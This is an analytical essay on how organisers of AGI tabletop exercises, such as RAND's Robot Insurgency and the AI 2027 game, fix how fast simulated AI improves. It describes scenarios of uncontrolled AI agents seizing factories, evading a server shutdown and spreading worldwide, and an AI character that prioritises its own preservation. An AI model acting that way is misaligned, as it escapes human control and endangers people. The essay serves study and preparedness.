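# How scenario writers and adjudicators set the pace of AI progress in AGI tabletop exercises

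## What is an AGI tabletop exercise, and who decides what its AI can do?

An AGI tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. A dozen or so people spend a few hours playing roles such as defence minister or head of an AI company. The organisers describe a crisis or a race set in the near future, the players argue about what to do, and the organisers then describe what happens next.

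The format of AGI tabletop exercises comes partly from emergency planning and partly from military wargaming. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) quotes a standard definition of a wargame as a simulation of selected aspects of a conflict, run on predetermined rules and data, which gives players practice in making decisions or gives analysts information about them. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, distinguishes formats by how the scenario develops. In a basic tabletop exercise, the scenario stays constant while people discuss it. In a more advanced one, pre-scripted messages change it. A game explores the consequences of players' decisions. AGI exercises take all these forms, but organisers use "game" and "exercise" for the same event, so the name is a poor guide to the form.

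AGI tabletop exercises are no longer rare. RAND, an American research institute, had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, and the count on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page is now in the hundreds. AI companies run them too, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*. Lawson (2026) complains in *The Day After 2* that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat they depict. Whether or not that is fair, it is a good reason to ask where the AI in a scenario got its abilities, which mostly came from the people who wrote and ran the exercise.

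### The parts of an exercise

*Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on one of its scenarios (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), shows how most parts of a tabletop exercise work. Ten to 16 participants play senior US officials, and a facilitator, who leads the discussion, plays the National Security Advisor. Play proceeds in turns, or rounds that each represent a stretch of time in the imagined world. In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and the group debates a response. The second turn opens a week later in the story, with news that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading. The exercise takes two hours, and the players need no preparation.

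Larger exercises have a control team, also called the white cell, which runs the event, passes information to players and decides what their actions lead to. That last task is called adjudication, and the team can do it by rules, judgement, dice or some mixture. Injects are new information or events that the organisers introduce during play. Emergency planners write their injects into a master scenario events list, which NACCHO, the US association of local health officials, describes as a chronological timeline of expected actions and scripted events.

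A debrief follows the exercise. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency, calls it a "hot wash" and lists three questions for it: whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well, and what gaps appeared. These are probably enough for a familiar event such as a power cut, but for AGI they leave out whether the technology in the scenario was believable. Some designers do ask about this. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, reveal any hidden facts at the end and have players record disagreements with how the facilitator resolved their actions, to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. The organisers may then write an after-action report, which is often all that outsiders see. RAND's analysts base theirs on notes from several runs.

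### Arrival, growth and military effect

"How fast does AI move in this game?" sounds like one question, but there are at least three quantities in it.

Arrival is the date an AI ability first exists in the game world, and growth is how quickly it improves after that. Together they make up the exercise's capability pace. Military effect is what the ability changes in war or deterrence, and capability pace does not determine it.

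The three can vary independently. An AI that writes excellent computer viruses could arrive next year and then barely improve for a decade, or it could arrive late and double in ability every month. In either case, an enemy with good backups and a few disconnected networks might carry on fighting. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that even if an AGI could launch more effective cyberattacks than anyone can today, its victim would not necessarily be defenceless. It adds that an AGI might find the route through prepared battlefield defences that involves the fewest losses, but those losses could still be heavy.

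Exercises tend to combine a powerful AI's arrival, its improvement and its effects on the world, because a crisis needs all of them at once. A scenario in which the AI arrived and improved but made little difference would be dull to play.

### Four places where organisers settle them

To see where people decide what the AI can do, suppose an exercise has two turns. In turn 1, a hostile state has an AI that can break into computer networks without human help. In turn 2, the AI is better at it.

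The **opening premise** is a fact about the game world that players must accept before they start. Here the writers state that it is 15 months from now and that the AI has a time horizon of ten hours, meaning it succeeds on half its attempts at intrusions that would take a skilled human hacker ten working hours. This sets the AI's arrival date for the game, and players must accept it even if they privately think such an AI is five years off or already here.

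The premise also includes everything the writers leave unchanged. If defenders in the example still have today's tools, the writers have given the attacker's new AI an advantage before play begins. Writers of real exercises understandably keep much of the world fixed too. Smith and colleagues set their crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that technology, geopolitics and known vulnerabilities stay much the same except where the scenario changes them. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, went further in a game that Kwa (2026) describes. Three METR researchers pretended to have AIs with a time horizon of about 200 hours, while the rest of the world kept the real technology of February 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours.

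**The length of a turn** affects how much the AI improves between turns, even when its growth rate is fixed. Suppose the writers also assume that the hacking AI's time horizon doubles every four months, so that after *t* months it is 10 × 2^(*t*/4) hours. If turn 2 comes a week later, the horizon grows from 10 hours to about 10.4, which no player would notice. If it comes three months later, the horizon reaches about 17 hours. If it comes two years later, the horizon reaches 640 hours, or roughly four months of a skilled person's working time.

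Turn lengths in actual exercises differ by at least this much. A turn in METR's game stood for half a day, while a round in *Intelligence Rising*, a game from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), stands for two years. Turn length also limits how often players can react. With two-year turns, the AI in the example doubles six times between one decision and the next.

**The injects.** Writers of a crisis scenario may never state a growth rate at all. They simply write the message that opens turn 2. In the example it is an intelligence report: the hostile state's AI now manages 40-hour intrusions and is inside the control systems of the power grid. Going from 10 hours to 40 takes two doublings. If the turns are six months apart, the AI doubles every three months. If they are a week apart, it doubles every three and a half days, which is an extraordinary claim about AI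 progress, and one that nobody in the room may have intended to make. (They could mean instead that the AI had the ability all along and had hidden it, but then they should tell the players so at some point.)

An inject can also introduce AGI's arrival during play. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes an exercise that centred on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. China's possible discovery of AGI entered the scenario as it evolved.

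In the example, the players order grid operators to disconnect their control systems. Someone on the control team then has to adjudicate, deciding whether the AI reaches those systems first. If it does, and a naval base loses power, the control team also has to decide whether the fleet can still sail, and the 40-hour figure will not help much with that.

For familiar weapons, military adjudicators can use look-up tables. Compton and colleagues describe forums at the US Naval War College where experts agree on the probabilities that go into these tables for common engagements, such as missiles against ships. There is no comparable record for an attack by an AI that does not exist yet, so rulings are likely to depend more on the control team's own view of AI. Adjudicators can decide how capable the AI is as well as what effects its actions have. In METR's game, the AIs succeeded at stated rates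 on tasks with easily checked results, but the gamemaster set their ability on less checkable work by deciding each turn how well they did.

In a guided discussion with a scripted second turn there may be almost no adjudication, and the injects do its work.

### Pace fixed from outside, and pace that players can change

Suppose the players in the example spend turn 1 negotiating a worldwide halt to the training of hacking AIs, and every state agrees. If the organisers wrote the turn 2 report before the exercise, the AI improves anyway. The facilitator may say that somebody cheated or that the new version was already finished, but nothing the players did could have changed the pace.

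In another design, the halt could slow AI progress. The control team might cut the time horizon in turn 2 from 40 hours to 12, or roll dice to see whether the agreement held. Players' choices also affect progress in one version of Avin and colleagues' role-play, where companies and governments allocate a limited stock of AI "talent" to projects on a technology tree, a preset map of which advances players can research and which must come first. Each unit of talent on a project earns one dice roll towards success, so a team that assigns more talent to an advance tends to get it sooner.

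This gives players real influence over pace, but only within the limits set by the designers, who decided which advances are on the tree, in what order, and how likely a roll is to succeed. If the designers left out the possibility that progress stalls, players cannot discover it during the game.

Many exercises mix the two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, runs one in which AI abilities grow at the speed set out in *AI 2027*, its published scenario of very rapid progress, while players choose freely how to respond. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in this exercise. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which his character grew more capable.

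### Why designers fix the pace

Time may well be the strongest reason. RAND's designers kept their sessions to two hours with no preparation so that they could repeat them with many audiences. A model of AI progress that players can influence takes time to explain and operate. METR completed four turns in its two hours, which covered two simulated days. *Intelligence Rising* began as free-form play, with an expert facilitator narrating the result of every action. Its makers later wrote rules for research options and for resolving actions, and CSER reports that this made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise needed to run them.

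Designers also want to watch people decide rather than produce a forecast. Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues wanted to know which judgements officials would struggle with, which capabilities they would want and which plans they would find missing. Keeping the AI the same across groups helps with this. If AI advances slowly for one group and quickly for another, nobody can tell whether their choices differed because of the people or the AI.

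The reason is sound, but it applies better to some findings than to others. RAND's players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and that would probably be true with a weaker AI too. Many also judged that current US capabilities could not cope with the attack, but that judgement depends directly on how strong the writers made the attack.

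Another reason designers have to choose a pace is that there is no accepted theory to build into the rules. Avin and colleagues start from the observation that AI researchers agree neither on the technology's long-term impacts nor on how long they will take to arrive. The AI Futures Project starts its game in April 2027 of its scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project's *About Us* page describes this as the last moment in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", so play covers the period whose pace the designers trust least. Expert disagreement explains why a designer must choose a pace, but not why every group should get the same one.

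The last reason, which is specific to this subject, is that nobody can play a mind much cleverer than any human the way a colonel can play an enemy general. The US Army War College faced this problem in 2019, when it gathered two dozen officers and civilian experts to work out how a wargame might represent military AI. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019) lists their workarounds: give the AI's side more time on the chess clock, more players, fresher information about the board, or orders that take effect at once while the opponent's arrive a turn late. These can represent an AI that is quicker or better informed, but they cannot supply a strategy that no human would have thought of. Adler, who played the AI for an afternoon, admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

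The organisers, or the group as a whole, declare the AI's superiority instead of acting it out. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in which the players shut down every server after an AI went rogue, but too late to stop it from hiding on a few computers. The players lost, but they did not act out the AI's victory. In the discussion afterwards, they largely agreed that it would probably beat them, perhaps by a method they would never think of.

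Having a language model play the AI does not remove Adler's difficulty, because present-day models are assumed to be weaker than the system in the scenario. The tools to do this already exist. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a platform on which language models play characters and write injects in response to players' decisions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, also objects that a language model in these roles can determine both what an actor attempts and what then becomes true in the simulated world. He argues that no such game should inform policy without an auditable case for its safety. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), written by a practitioner, lets models draft the scenario, the injects and even the rulings, but has a person make the final decision on what happened.

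## How do crisis scenarios and their injects set the pace before anyone acts?

In a crisis scenario, the AI has usually done something terrible before play begins, so the writers have already had to decide how quickly it became capable of doing it. RAND's Day After AGI series is a good example because RAND publishes its premises along with the players' conclusions.

Most sessions simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis. After the expert's briefing, the players discuss objectives, options and consequences. Their fictional staffs have already prepared some of the options. These are unlikely to include a measure that takes a year to carry out, because it would not help in a crisis that lasts a week. The players then try to agree on what to recommend.

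In turn 2, the players receive another briefing, in which the crisis has changed, "usually for the worse", according to Smith and colleagues. The players advise again, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first answer. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it. The blog A Horse of Peas calls this use of a disaster "prospective hindsight", because the severity of the aftermath draws attention to what came before the disaster.

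Girven put the first 52 runs at more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people per session. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots. Two Moonshots opens with China announcing a $200 billion plan to reach AGI within twelve months. Each scenario accounts for only a small part of the hundreds of sessions RAND has run. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games, and the Robot Insurgency report draws on four.

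### A method designed for nuclear weapons

Lawson traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned it into a method ten years later. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) describe in *"The Day After..." Study* four series of exercises for the US Air Force, with more than 200 participants from government, the military, the press and research organisations. The scenarios were set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. In each, somebody used nuclear weapons, and teams had to work out a policy for a hypothetical president.

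The teams' answers varied with the setting. In the Middle East and Korea, where they saw substantial threats to US interests, most favoured military engagement. In the other two they leaned, rather unhappily, towards staying out. The writers had supplied the nuclear attack, but these reactions came out of the exercises themselves.

The method had an advantage in 1993 because everyone at the table knew roughly what a nuclear weapon does, even if a player doubted that anyone would use one. In an AGI exercise, the writers have to make up the AI's abilities as well as its use, and the players have no physics or history to check them against.

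As early as 1993, an exercise's premises included an assumption about pace. Millot and colleagues assumed that some growth in the number of nuclear-armed states was inevitable, and most of their players later doubted that non-proliferation policies would succeed. The players were Washington professionals who may well have thought so anyway, but an exercise in which proliferation has already happened is a poor way to find out whether they did.

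RAND soon applied the format to computer attacks, whose effects were much less certain. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* used exercises to explore the security consequences of the country's dependence on computers for electric power, money flow and air traffic. In a 1996 RAND scenario that Lawson cites, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. He observes that in the real war with Iran, thirty years later, cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response. One miss proves little, particularly as RAND was not making a forecast, but the writers had to imagine the weapon's effect, and Lawson says that effect has not come true.

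### A near date and an unchanged world

RAND sets its AGI crises only 12 to 18 months ahead because, as Smith and colleagues explain, AI is improving so fast that people want to know what a crisis might look like in the short term. RAND began running Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and set its first turn less than a year ahead, in late 2025 or early 2026.

AI companies have chosen similar dates for their own exercises. According to Lawson's summary of Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026), they think a cyberattack is the most likely cause of a catastrophe and expect it within six to 12 months.

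RAND's reason for choosing a near date is fair, but the date fits badly with the other half of the premise, that technology and known vulnerabilities stay much as they are. If AI improves fast enough to produce a global crisis within 18 months, it probably also improves the tools people use to find software flaws and monitor their networks. Some of RAND's players seem to have noticed this. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, at least some players argued that defence against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI too, and they wanted a plan for developing it in the middle of a cyberattack.

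Scenario writers have a practical reason to keep institutions as they are today. An official who knows today's Treasury can play it, while a briefing on how ten institutions had changed would use up most of the two hours.

The date the writers choose for the crisis also affects how a group ranks preparations when it backcasts after playing the scenario. Some players suggested requiring physical shutdown switches on robots and other networked machines. If the crisis is 15 months away, such a rule would reach only the newest machines, and officials would do better to spend their time on emergency plans. If it is ten years away, the switches might be among the most useful things they could order.

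RAND does not use a single view of AI progress across the series. Smith and colleagues say that the scenarios cover multiple levels of AI capability "depending on the problem being presented to the participants". So the writers start with a problem and choose an AI that could cause it. For Robot Insurgency, they decided to "lean into" the loss of control over AI. They thought it unclear how this would happen but worth addressing because the potential damage is so large. That is a reasonable way to choose a topic for contingency planning, but it means that the writers set the pace of AI progress in the scenario to fit the size of the crisis they needed.

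RAND has also asked people to forecast such an event instead of assuming it in a scenario. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. A forecaster who thought the attack unlikely could enter a low probability, but a player who thinks so still has to spend two hours responding to it.

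### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months with 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 people in another were junior analysts. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion.

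Turn 1 opens after a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers used computer-controlled systems, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

Every group argued about the culprit. If China had done it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. It would be very hard to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

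In turn 2, the players get confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents were to blame. In the week between turns, the agents have spread through computer-controlled systems worldwide and begun acting on their own, for example by taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. All four groups now wanted to work with China and attack the agents, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

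Some of the resulting conclusions follow almost directly from what the writers had fixed, while the players could easily have reached others differently.

| What players concluded | What the writers had fixed | Could it have come out otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Current US capabilities could not cope, and an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible | The agents had already spread worldwide, and defences were about as good as today's | Hardly. Players might have thought agents in a single data centre containable |
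| Governments need plans and diplomatic channels before the crisis | One week passes between turns | Partly. A slower crisis would leave time to set some of them up |
| The government must be able to identify an attacker quickly | The attacker's identity is unknown in turn 1 | Partly. The writers supplied the uncertainty, but players decided how much depended on it |
| The best responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI exclude one another | Several culprits are possible | Yes. Players could have found one response that suited every culprit |
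| The United States should cooperate with China against a rogue AI | The agents threaten every country | Yes. Players could have suspected China of releasing them |
| Civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, or might wreck systems needed for recovery | Nothing about the role of civilians | Yes. Players disagreed about it and did not settle the matter |

A hurried reader is most likely to take away the top row. Smith and colleagues say openly that the players' pessimism came from how far the agents had spread in the scenario, but readers will much more easily remember "officials doubt that the US could stop a rogue AI."

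Players can also give the AI agents abilities that the scenario writers never mentioned. One group reasoned that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so it asked for secure means of communication. Once players have accepted that an AI can take over factories on several continents, it is hard for them to argue that it couldn't also compromise the phone network.

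RAND has offered a way to separate the players' judgements from the premise. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might let players analyse and attribute the attack rapidly, or give them infrastructure better protected by earlier investment. If players with better-protected power and water systems still found the attack nearly unstoppable, the conclusion in the top row would deserve more weight. The same comparison would work with a slower AI.

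### What goes into one inject

To believe the message that opens turn 2 of Robot Insurgency, a player has to accept at least seven things about the AI and the world around it, even though the message contains no growth rate or measure of ability.

In the scenario, the agents exist by early 2026 at the latest, and they can go from an attack to a worldwide presence within a week.

Secrecy makes that date feel more sudden. Somebody presumably trained the AI behind the agents and tested it at least a little, yet the players heard nothing from the developer, its rivals or any intelligence agency. If they had been warned six months earlier that a company's agents were getting out of their test environments, they would have seen it coming and had a chance to act, even if the underlying progress had been the same. Writers can make gradual progress look like a jump by hiding the early part of it.

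The agents must also be reliable. Taking over a factory requires a chain of steps, such as getting into the network, finding the machines that matter, learning how they work and locking out the staff. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time completes the whole chain on only about 35% of its attempts, compared with about 90% if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time. A writer who simply has the agents succeed is therefore assuming either that they are close to 99% reliable at each step or that the defenders won't catch them when they repeatedly fail.

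The scale of deployment also matters, because agents need computers to run on and machines to control. How many factories in early 2026 could software have operated with the staff locked out? The premise that technology has not changed much should keep the number fairly low, but an inject that mentions "factories" without a number leaves each player to imagine how many.

Friction is easy to leave out, because a briefing is short and friction is dull. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, reviews why publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of the strategic effects that people expected of them. Attackers, Sulmeyer finds, have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complex classification rules and to assemble enough experts. He argues that AI will significantly expand the strategic potential of cyberattacks,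 but that it will not change the three obstacles equally. In turn 2 of Robot Insurgency they seem to have vanished together. (A rogue AI would at least be free of the classification rules.)

The strength of offence relative to defence is a separate assumption, since a skilled attacker may still meet a good defence. In *Red Kraken*, a game from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US team set up its defences before the attack, and the Chinese side then disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days while rail and aviation kept going. Compared with Robot Insurgency, this result shows how wide a range of damage writers can choose from. It isn't evidence that Robot Insurgency is too pessimistic, because *Red Kraken*'s own rules produced the result.

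Finally, the players learn for certain within a week who did it, which changes the humans' speed more than the AI's. A report on several cyber crisis games in The Republic of Agora (2025) found that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. If Robot Insurgency had left the culprit in doubt for another turn, the players would probably have hesitated for longer, giving the same agents more time to spread.

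### The same message at three speeds

The three messages below are invented examples, and each could open turn 2 of an exercise like Robot Insurgency. After each one, the players must decide whether to order water plants to disconnect from the internet. In all three, on the day of the first attack, the agents needed 48 hours to break into a well-defended plant.

In an accelerating version, the agents improve during the week:

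> One week after the attack, investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents now need only three hours to break into a well-defended water plant. Operators ask whether they should disconnect.

In a hidden version, they do not improve at all:

> It is one week after the attack. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents still need 48 hours to break into a well-defended water plant, but they have been inside several hundred plants since last winter and are now becoming active. Operators ask whether they should disconnect.

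And in a gradual version, the story moves on by six months:

> Six months after the attack, investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents now need 24 hours to break into a well-defended water plant. Operators catch about half the attempts and usually restore service within a week. They ask whether to disconnect.

The time the agents need per plant has fallen from 48 hours to three in seven days, so their speed has doubled four times, or once every 42 hours. At that rate, after another week they would need about 11 minutes per plant, and almost any plan that required a meeting would be too late. In the gradual version, the speed doubles once in six months. The players have time to install backups and perhaps to pass a law, and disconnecting every plant at once may well do more harm than the agents.

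To the players, the hidden version looks as sudden as the accelerating version because hundreds of plants fail within days, but the AI has made no progress since the first attack. The main task is to search the plants that the agents have already entered, and the lesson for planners is about the detection that failed last winter.

RAND's summary of its turn 2, in which the agents "had now proliferated", fits both the accelerating version and the hidden one. Two players in the same session could respond to quite different AIs. An extra sentence in the briefing would prevent this and force the writers to decide what they meant.

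### A virus and a freely available model

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an accident releases an AI-generated virus that causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

Before an AI's design for a virus can cause a pandemic, somebody has to do a good deal of laboratory work to make the virus, and the virus has to infect people and spread between them. Players can infer from a pandemic that all of this worked once, but not how often it failed. An AI whose designs work once in a thousand attempts could cause the same outbreak as one whose designs nearly always work. The next outbreak is likely to come much sooner with the more reliable AI, which matters if several groups are racing to cause one.

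This may be why the players' central dispute remained unresolved even though the scenario involved an AI-made pandemic. Shenk and colleagues report that the players' advice depended partly on whether they judged AI to be a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Roughly, a force multiplier helps people who could already have made a biological weapon, while a game changer makes it possible for people who could not. A single AI-made pandemic is consistent with either view.

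The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That recommendation depends very little on the assumed pace of AI, since detecting an unusual outbreak early would be useful whether the virus came from an AI, an ordinary laboratory or a bat. Their wish to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons depends much more on the race that the writers wrote into the scenario.

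An inject can also set how fast an ability spreads from one developer to everyone else. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the Day After format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Groups of 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 1, the government could put pressure on the model's developer. In turn 2, the officials lost that leverage because a competing model with equal abilities and few safeguards had been released with open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

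In that message, a freely available model catches up with the leading one between two turns, while the best available AI does not improve. If catching up had taken another year in the story, restricting access to FlowGPT might have left a year to repair vulnerable systems. Officials who learn that the gap has already closed are likely to conclude that such restrictions achieve little. Their concern that open-weight models are harder to monitor would apply whenever such a model appeared.

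### The case for forcing a decision

Designers can reply that an exercise about crises needs a crisis. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects are potentially so large, and so uncertain in their details, that the US government probably cannot deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through incidents that require a response. On that view, it makes sense to present officials with an incident and see what they lack. It would be realistic to tell them that the agents may or may not be getting better and that analysts hope to know more next month, but the officials might well spend two hours asking for more information.

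The reply works when the finding would stay much the same at another speed. Robot Insurgency produced several such findings. Because players did not know who the attacker was, they looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense in any case, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Those measures would also make sense against the slower agents of the gradual version. The exercise needed a frightening inject to get officials to discuss them, and it matters little that a different one would have been equally plausible.

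It works less well for conclusions about urgency, or about whether existing tools are good enough. Sytsma's report opens with the warning that economic and social disruption from AGI "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond." Players in nearly every one of the 26 games raised the rapid displacement of whole categories of workers. Such a warning compares the speed of disruption with the speed of the government's response. Participants from government and business know a lot about how slowly benefits systems and legislatures move, and their testimony on that is valuable. But nobody at the table has seen AGI replace workers, so the scenario has to supply the speed at which that happens.

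A scenario can also force a decision while players are uncertain about the AI. Turn 1 of Robot Insurgency withholds the attacker's identity, and the players still had plenty to decide. In the European exercises, officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on what its developer told them, which became one of the main topics of discussion. RAND's designers are evidently comfortable making players act on incomplete information, so they could also leave players uncertain about the AI's rate of improvement.

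A series of crisis scenarios also gives players little practice with earlier decisions, such as whether to restrict a model because of a few odd test results. Backcasting helps somewhat, but players who look back from 26 deaths in Los Angeles already know the danger was real. Officials would have to act on the odd test results without knowing that.

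## What happens when an exercise follows a published AI forecast?

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts before anything has gone badly wrong, so players can make some of the early decisions that a crisis scenario leaves out. Its pace comes from the project's *AI 2027*, a published forecast that anyone can read and dispute. The forecast is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AIs take over more and more of its research. In December 2027 the AIs reach superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

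A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. AI Futures Project reports more than 30 sessions, with players from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, congressional offices and the press. Play begins in April 2027 of the story with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best human programmers faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. China has already stolen its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can run its own version.

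The organisers trust their story up to April because they expect no major government intervention before somebody automates the work of a research engineer, and they doubt that any AGI company will soon have security good enough to stop China. After April, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. It makes sense for human players to take over then, because nobody can predict a frightened president's decisions by extrapolating trends.

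But the exercise still takes the AI's abilities from the forecast after April, when the forecast is weakest. For 2025 and 2026, the AI Futures Project mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the forecast depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which its writers consider much harder to predict.

Most runs end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs have escalated to a third world war. The invasions result from the players' choices and the facilitator's rulings, whereas superintelligence arrives on the forecast's timeline unless players stop it. How often it arrives is therefore some evidence of how hard players find it to stop, but not of whether the timeline is accurate.

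### Fixed speed and random values

Adler played the AI, alongside people playing a US President, a chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. The forecast fixed how fast his character would improve but not its values, so he began by rolling dice to determine them. The roll went badly, giving him a character that wasn't evil but would put its own preservation above what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

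The organisers randomise the AI's values because, as Adler says, they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. They are also very unsure about speed, but they have published a probability distribution for it and have much less for values. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, says in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he is generally confused about the chance that alignment (getting an AI to have the intended goals) would go well. He says the closest the team came to estimating it was a list of goals an AI might have.

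The dice decide the question that has hardly been forecast, while the pace of AI progress stays fixed, even though its forecast has very wide error margins. A practical reason to fix the pace is that a low roll for the arrival of superintelligence could end the game in the first turn, and a high roll could leave a dozen people role-playing ordinary politics for four hours.

Facilitators also roll dice when players' plans conflict. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, calls its facilitator "Reality". This person plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that China's player tries to steal the next model just after the company's player has tightened security. The facilitator might use their own judgment to set the chance of success at one in three, then roll a six-sided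 die and let the theft succeed on a one or a two.

The Montréal session also begins in January 2028 instead of April 2027, with an AI that works like a remote employee. The later date delays the AI's arrival but need not change how fast it improves afterwards, which matters more to the players once play begins.

### How 118 years of research become nine months

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the predicted speed of AI progress after the superhuman coder. It divides the route to superintelligence into three steps. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need with no AI help and no additional training compute, and then how many times faster the work would go with AI.

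The first step is from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers and works faster. Humans alone would probably need about four years to make this step, although there is a 15% chance that the coder already has the research skills. A superhuman coder makes research five times as fast, which would cut four years to about ten months. As the AI improves, the speed-up rises to 25 by the end of the step. A simulation that raises it gradually gives a median of roughly four months.

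The next two steps would take humans 19 years and 95 years, with AI eventually making research 2,000 times as fast. On these estimates, 118 years of human research fit into about 13 months. *AI 2027* fits them into nine months, from March to December 2027, which is a little faster than its authors' median estimate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is very uncertain. Their 80% range for the last step, with humans working alone, is 2.4 years to a million years. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. At three months a turn, an exercise would take between one turn and more than 290 to reach it. The two based their estimates on their own reasoning and on surveys of AI researchers, and later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

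### How many turns do the players get?

In the Montréal version, a turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. If superintelligence is nine months away, players get between three and nine turns.

Three turns give players very few chances to make decisions, and the last turn is the biggest problem because progress in the story is uneven. Kokotajlo and Lifland's first step takes five months, the second three and the last only one. If turns begin in April, July and October, players make their final decisions when the AI is somewhat better than the best human researchers. By the time another turn would begin, it is superintelligent.

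Nine turns would be better, but at half an hour each they would take four and a half hours, longer than the session. Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* announced a Munich session with ten-minute turns, each covering one month. At that pace, nine months would fit into an hour and a half, but the players representing a government would have only ten minutes to reach a decision.

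To see what this does to diplomacy, suppose that the United States and China need six months to agree on a halt and three more to put inspectors into each other's data centres. (These figures are invented, and an arms-control negotiator might find them optimistic.)

| Assumed pace after the superhuman coder | Months to superintelligence | Turns of three months | Turns of one month | Months left once inspectors are in place |
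|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times faster than *AI 2027* | about 2 | 1 | 2 | None, and talks have barely begun |
| *AI 2027* | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's median in 2025 | 13 | 4 or 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Lifland's median in 2026 | 24 | 8 | 24 | 15 |
| Five times slower than *AI 2027* | 45 | 15 | 45 | 36 |

All five rows are within what the forecasters themselves take seriously. The AI Futures Project wrote in *AI 2027* that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. The two-year figure is the one Lifland gives to AXRP, and he puts his 80th percentile at about ten years. (He now counts from a slightly weaker milestone, an AI that could replace all of a company's human coders.)

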